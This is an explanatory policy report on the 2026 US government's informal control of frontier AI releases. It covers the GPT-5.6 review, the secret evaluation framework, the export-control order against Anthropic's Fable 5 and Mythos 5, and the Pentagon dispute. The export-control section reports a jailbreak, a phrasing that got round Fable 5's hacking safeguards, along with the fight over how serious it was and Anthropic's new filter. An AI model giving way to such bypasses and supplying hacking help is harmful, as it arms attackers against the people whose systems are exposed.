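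Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had overreacted to predictable concerns after failing to prepare for them or hire the experts it needed. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (reproduced by PYMNTS). Khan worked for a rival administration, but the dates support his complaint about preparation. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also describes the process in these weeks as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 had passed a test by 8 July or officials just had no objections left.

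### Who chooses the first users

Before the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who would get early access to their models. The White House had already objected once, when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations on top of the roughly 50 that had it. The White House was concerned about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government.

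In July CNBC reported that the administration had gone further and was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. The story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases.

That reply does not address the report, because choosing who gets a model first is a different power from approving its release. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence of a settled practice, but their account is close to what Altman had told his staff three weeks earlier. The arrangement they described also goes beyond the order, under which developers and the government choose partners together.

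There are good reasons to give officials some say. They may know which power companies foreign hackers are probing, or that a security firm is not what it claims to be. Developers also have a commercial interest in whom they choose, and CNBC noted that they had often included major business customers. A rural hospital that buys little software is unlikely to be near the top of a developer's list, but the order at least directs officials to consider it.

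Early access is valuable because those who have it can find and fix their own flaws first. An administration that grants it by unpublished criteria can reward its friends. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. If officials did this in secret, the Center argues, the party left out might never learn of it. The Center cites no actual case of partisan selection.

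### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for carrying out section 3. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really refuse. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

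The next day officials discussed it with the industry. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those who met officials, and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

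Reports conflict on whether any company had read the White House's AI framework before the meeting. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people who said those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final version. The companies that had seen anything by September were mostly large. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations, according to Semafor reporting summarised in The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

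Little is known about what the framework contains. Three people connected to the order gave Axios the most detailed leak, which The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) retells. In that account, the framework covers closed models whose capabilities could threaten national security and exempts open-source ones. It has developers place a model under review in a secure environment, gives several officials access, and limits how the developer's own employees can use the model for the 30 days.

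Parts of this account are plausible, but it is a second-hand report of what anonymous sources said. The Blaze also reports that the whole framework is classified, while The Next Web reports that only the benchmarks and thresholds are. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, which supports The Next Web's version. The limit on employees is the strangest detail, because nothing in the order suggests it and a developer kept away from its own model for a month would struggle to finish its safety tests.

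Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for records about the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal documents. The government handed over 132 pages, which the group shared with Marcus. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as "very partly" revealed, as the records have shown little so far.

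The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare by Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique. As of 4 December, there appear to be no reports that it has been published.

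Keeping the framework secret favours large developers. A large company that attended the briefing knows what the government wants and can plan its launch around it, while a small one has to decide whether to volunteer for a procedure it has not read. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this argument in a letter to the White House. They said secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and asked for the framework to be published.

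De Mooy, who considers pre-release review reasonable in principle, thinks the government could publish a good deal without revealing its tests. American export rules have long set public thresholds, such as encryption key length or hardware performance, so that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish a list of the hacking abilities that trigger a review. Developers might then build models that fall just short of those abilities, but that would be a smaller problem than leaving most of the industry to guess what triggers a review.

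### What allied governments can expect

Allied governments have even less information than small American developers. The order doesn't mention them, and it neither forbids a developer to show a covered model to a foreign government nor provides a way to do it. Axios reported in August that keeping the framework private would leave allies unsure, and in October Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

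Countries run much of the same software, so if an American partner uses a new model to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the manufacturer issues a fix, hospitals in Canada and Germany benefit too. But a Canadian hospital also has its own systems, which no American partner will check. The hospital has to wait for its own access to the model, and in the meantime it can't know whether attackers have a similar tool.

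With GPT-5.6, this wait lasted 13 days. The first users were a small set of American companies, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The delay was short, but no ally could have known in advance how long it would last or which official could shorten it. A government that wants to test a model before its citizens use it now has reason to ask Washington as well as the developer, but there is no published procedure for asking.

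### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. The name follows his 29 September order that federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

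Four officials lead it, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives their backgrounds:

- Jay Clayton, its head, is the Director of National Intelligence and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.
- Emil Michael is the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. He used to be Uber's chief business officer.
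- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump's announcement gave no timetable and did not explain what powers or oversight duties the Force would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton has said the Force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He offered finance as a model, where regulators and banks worked out together how to measure risk.

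It is unclear how the Force fits with the June order. Section 3 gives the NSA's director the decision on covered models and does not mention the Director of National Intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission or the personnel office. Of the six people named, only Bessent heads a department with a leading role under section 3. Companies that didn't know in June whether to deal with the White House or the Commerce Department now have a third possible point of contact. The Force could reduce the confusion by becoming the only one, but the announcement doesn't require the other agencies to go through it.

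So far, the known work of the administration's AI task force concerns the voluntary September accord. On 3 December, task force members met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA, each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and the companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same day. These dates concern how companies supervise themselves, and none requires a company to wait for the government before releasing a model.

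### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Support for the term comes from more than one political camp. By the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation had called the order a de facto, involuntary licensing regime in its post. The post's author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached the same view in August. It argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, beginning with the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models on 12 June. The Center believes OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed to the White House's request two weeks later.

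The administration answers that the framework is voluntary, that the order disclaims licensing and that officials do not approve releases. It can also point to an argument in Just Security, an online law journal, that it could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Courts would quickly block any attempt to create one without that authority.

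This legal argument is sound within its limits, but it also helps explain why critics worry about an informal system. A court can strike down a rule that requires a permit, but a request that a company has accepted is much harder to challenge, because there may be no formal decision for a judge to examine and the company may not want to sue.

Officials and critics also disagree about what happened on 8 July. Critics consider the green light an approval, but an official could reply that the White House had asked for a delay and then stopped asking, which is not the same as granting permission. The distinction would matter in court, but it made no difference to OpenAI's customers, who got the model the day after officials were satisfied.

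OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 fits de facto licensing. The company had planned an open launch, but gave it up at the government's request and waited for clearance. The term applies even though OpenAI agreed to this, because a company that had no choice would be under ordinary licensing.

The evidence since August that this has become a general system is thin, partly because the framework is secret. Google took part in the voluntary review with Gemini 4 Argon, for example, but outsiders do not know whether it waited for an answer before releasing the model to the public. Nobody outside the process can read the standards or check whether a model has ever failed them, so the Center for American Progress goes too far when it writes that Trump now determines the standards models must meet. If The Blaze's account of the leak is right, open-source models are exempt, so any such system would cover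 only part of the industry.

Comparing the present arrangement to licensing may also make it look better than it is. An ordinary licensing authority publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant appeal. In June, OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal refusal to appeal against. But unlike an applicant for a licence, it still had the right to ignore the White House and release the model.

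If a developer used that right and suffered no consequences, that would be much better evidence that the system is voluntary than another denial from the administration. The Center for American Progress describes no such case, and it regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that might try.

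## The export-control order against Anthropic's models

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up the voluntary review, Commerce used this power to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

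In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report on the text. That made the letter riskier to ignore than the White House's request two weeks later that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI had the legal right to refuse that request. Lawyers still disagree about whether Commerce had the authority to send the letter.

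### From launch to shutdown and back

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and had no end date.

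Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations from the licence requirement. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

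| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Second Commerce letter | None | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic restores their access |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | General public | Listed US organisations, with talks about adding more |

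Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the directive as revoked on 30 June. S&P Global (2026) later described the outcome as a partial reversal. The confusion may come from Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving that model to more of its partners, at home and abroad. It was doing so by agreement, since the licence requirement had been lifted.

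The government got more from the talks than a repaired safeguard. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, have its staff help the testers, report significant bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. Commerce first forced a withdrawal, then chose the recipients, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had accepted conditions.

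### The disputed bypass

The first letter gave no reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public account of the government's thinking, which came from David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

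Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Neither this statement nor its later one mentions an earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

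By 30 June Anthropic had tested the claim further. Several less capable models, including one of its own and one of OpenAI's, found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

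These results are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not new, but weaker evidence about what somebody else might have obtained with more effort. Officials may have been worried about that because the model underneath Fable 5 was as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and the government has published no tests to compare them with.

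Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing body inside the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap, or CAISI may have done its tests after the letter, but only CAISI's own findings could settle the question.

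Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and customers get little benefit from these extra refusals if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believes. Even if it was as grave as Sacks said, Anthropic was able to repair it in less than three weeks, so officials might have got the same repair by setting a short deadline, without a worldwide shutdown. Sacks would answer that they had tried asking. Which side is right depends on what they said to each other before 12 June, and neither has published a record of it.

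### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and lawful permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. Anthropic still disabled both models for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Checking users' citizenship would have been difficult even with more notice. An online service can usually determine roughly where a user is, but neither location nor a payment card shows citizenship. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from what it said were hundreds of millions of customers, and a way to stop people from sharing accounts.

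Business customers made the problem worse because many of them reach a model through an API, where Anthropic sees requests from a company's software and may know nothing about the person behind each one. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they could breach the rule indirectly, for example if an internal tool passed a foreign contractor's question to Fable 5, or if their software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic would have had to rely on each of these companies to check its own staff and customers.

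Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few organisations whose staff it could verify. The second letter allowed something like this for Mythos 5, but Lutnick also exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. On the evening of 12 June, with penalties for every mistake and perhaps ninety minutes to act, shutting the models off completely was the only safe way to comply.

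Rozenshtein pointed out that the restriction on Anthropic's own employees might keep some of the researchers best able to fix the model's safeguards from working on it. The government removed that restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

### The powers that Commerce cited

An "is informed" letter is a notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once because BIS need not publish the letter or consult anyone outside government first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreigner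 rather than a few suspect buyers.

BIS must base such a letter on a provision in its regulations, and here it chose 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military intelligence. The rule allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach, or be useful to, the military-intelligence services of certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but says that using this rule to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, has no precedent.

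Commerce could reply that an item can reach Russia or China through another country. A developer that cannot tell who is using an account cannot distinguish a Canadian customer from an intelligence officer with that customer's password. Semafor reported that officials also had a more specific concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a good reason to cut off that partner, but a weaker one to cut off Canada. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence use Commerce had in mind.

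The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This provision lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never before used it against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It suits a fast-moving technology better than the military-intelligence rule because it isn't tied to a list of countries. But in a letter to Lutnick, four House members read the same section as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce treats something as an emerging technology. They asked whether the department had done either.

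Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export or transfer. For users in the United States, it relied on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exists because a foreign engineer who learns in Texas how to build a missile part can take that knowledge home without carrying anything through customs.

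### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. The model runs in a data centre and sends her a few lines of text. The weights stay there, and she never sees the model's code or design. To call this a deemed export to Canada, Commerce has to say that Anthropic released the model's technology to her.

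*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is a considerable stretch. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release, because neither reveals how the technology works. BIS had also issued opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown interprets them to mean that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

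If the essay is right, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States. The letter's treatment of users abroad has a similar weakness. It referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, but a customer in Toronto receives only the model's answers.

The House also acted as if the law did not yet reach this far when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. The bill would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill doesn't prove that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt about existing law. Still, the House had voted to grant the power months before Commerce claimed it in June.

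Commerce's case depends on what it says was exported, and it is strongest for the model weights. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay also says that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release. This would support controls on Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but not on ordinary customers, who never receive them.

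Commerce lacked a specific rule even for the weights. In 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to require a licence for an item that is not on the list, but a developer reading the published list in early June would have found no warning that its model might need one.

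Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers may themselves be technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use other items. Some hacking tools are already under export control. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one, that information would have crossed the border even if the model had not. This argument addresses what officials feared, but it would justify blocking only answers that contain such information, not a corrected spreadsheet formula. To block every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones, which brings the argument back to the disputed jailbreak. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named the models as the controlled items and did not identify dangerous answers or the tools they might help to build.

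Commerce could also point to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. On this view, a developer that sells unlimited answers is gradually handing over its technology, even though it guards the weights. Anthropic would find the point awkward to dismiss, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

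The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is almost unreadable. A skilled engineer can slowly and with difficulty reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a model's answer should not count as a release just because someone might use it to distil the model.

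The comparison is persuasive on the text of the rule, but it may understate the danger. A distilled model can be commercially useful without matching the original, and copying a model is much easier to automate than reverse engineering used to be. But distillation requires a very large number of answers, so limiting how many questions an account may ask, or banning accounts that behave like copiers, would address it more directly than a ban that also covers a Canadian working on a spreadsheet. The letter also left foreigners free to question Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which was itself a strong model.

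Another possible defence for Anthropic was that export rules exempt software already widely available to the public. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because Anthropic would be claiming both that its customers never receive the model and that the model has been widely distributed among them. Lawyers can present the two claims as alternatives, and a court might prefer the first.

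The government would probably not have done better under another law. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

On the public evidence, Commerce had a good claim to control foreign access to the weights and an arguable one to control particular dangerous answers. Its claim to control all use of the models by any foreigner was weak. Rozenshtein assessed the government's position somewhat more favorably, calling its legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export.

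### Why the June order did not prevent the letter

The licensing disclaimer in the executive order of 2 June did not protect Anthropic, because the disclaimer covers only the review created by that order, and Commerce acted under the 2018 Act. Trump could have told Commerce not to use export controls on models, but he did not do so in the executive order.

At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the review was voluntary. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. By his account, a developer that skips the voluntary review risks a letter from BIS.

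### Who could review the decision

The Commerce Department did not need anyone else's agreement to impose the licence requirement in Lutnick's letter. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Those three departments normally review export licence applications, and would normally have reviewed any application from Anthropic.

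Commerce restored access by removing the licence requirement rather than by granting a licence. Its second letter said that a licence "will no longer be required" for the listed organisations, and four days later the department dropped the requirement altogether. This was faster for Anthropic, but it also meant that the official who had imposed the restriction decided when the company had done enough, with no published test for either decision.

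The courts were a limited check. Section 4821 of title 50, also part of the 2018 Act, exempts most decisions under the Act from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies. It also removes the ordinary duty to consult the public before making a rule. Someone harmed by an export control can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. Judges tend to demand a clear breach in such cases, so a merely unreasonable decision may survive.

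Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for trial lawyers, sued the US government over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company said that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because rivals would pull ahead while it waited, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic did not sue, and its spokesperson responded to Legion's suit by saying that the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

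Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and the law on international emergency powers. It also invoked the protection for informational materials. The exemption in section 4821 would have been an obvious defence for the government. Legion's best chance was its claim that Commerce had no statutory power over remote access at all, since that kind of claim can survive the exemption.

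Legion LegalTech v. United States ended without a ruling on whether answering a prompt is an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion then dropped the case. One of its lawyers discussed the dismissal with the legal news service Law360 in July, as her firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, less time than a court usually needs to reach a final judgment, and once they were gone the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide.

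On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions and a deadline of 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who in the administration would decide when access could return, and by what criteria. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

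The question about rival models mattered because Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, Anthropic was challenging the label in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This does not prove that Commerce singled the company out, and a warning from one of Anthropic's own major investors is a reason for concern unrelated to politics. Publishing a comparison with other models would have been the simplest way to address the suspicion of unequal treatment.

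The July hearing was about the BIS budget, and the administration wanted to raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Control over the budget gives Congress some leverage over how the bureau uses its powers in future, but it could not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

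## Why companies agree to requests they may refuse

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, but it agreed. A company in that position has to consider the consequences of refusing, because it may later need something from the officials who made the request.

The government can make refusal worse for a company in several ways. As a large customer, it can stop buying from the company or tell its contractors to do the same. It can threaten an order, and the threat is more convincing if it has recently issued one, as the Commerce Department had against Anthropic two weeks earlier. It can also investigate the company. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent security incidents and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.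 The incidents were reason enough to investigate, and no public evidence connects the inquiry to a release. But the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that deals with the Force is dealing with someone who can investigate it.

Goodwill is harder to observe. A company on good terms with officials may hear about a new policy early, or get the benefit of the doubt when one of its models causes a problem. It can lose these advantages without anyone making a formal decision.

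The best-documented refusal came from Anthropic, in a dispute with the Pentagon that began before any of the release decisions of 2026.

### The Pentagon's demands

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

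That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

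The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither of these things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who could set the limits. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting it beyond what the law required, while Anthropic thought the law had gaps.

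On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The threats were still consistent as bargaining tactics, because both would make refusing worse for Anthropic.

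Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A day later OpenAI signed a contract for the Pentagon's classified systems. The Center for American Progress believes OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million. Over a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

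### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before those of other customers. It also lets the government direct where materials, services and facilities go. Officials can demand information from industry under the Act, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 reporting rule.

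The government could probably have used the Act to make Anthropic give the Pentagon priority for a product it already sold, but its power to change the terms is less clear. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

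The Pentagon had a good reply, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. Removing the restrictions would have meant deleting a clause, without any engineering work. If Claude itself had refused a task because of how Anthropic trained it, the Pentagon would have needed a different model, and the Act does not clearly provide for ordering a company to design one. The Act also would not have made illegal surveillance legal.

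The Act is poorly suited to stopping a public release. The president can use its priority and allocation powers to control general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A developer can serve the same model to millions of people, so the model is not scarce in the way that steel was in 1950, though the computing power needed to run it might be.

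### The supply-chain-risk designation in court

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic won in California but lost in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
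|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious error | Harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation | This designation stands |

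Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. A Pentagon memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating it as a risk. The day after the designation, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract. Lin found it hard to believe that Michael feared sabotage from a company he was still trying to hire. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

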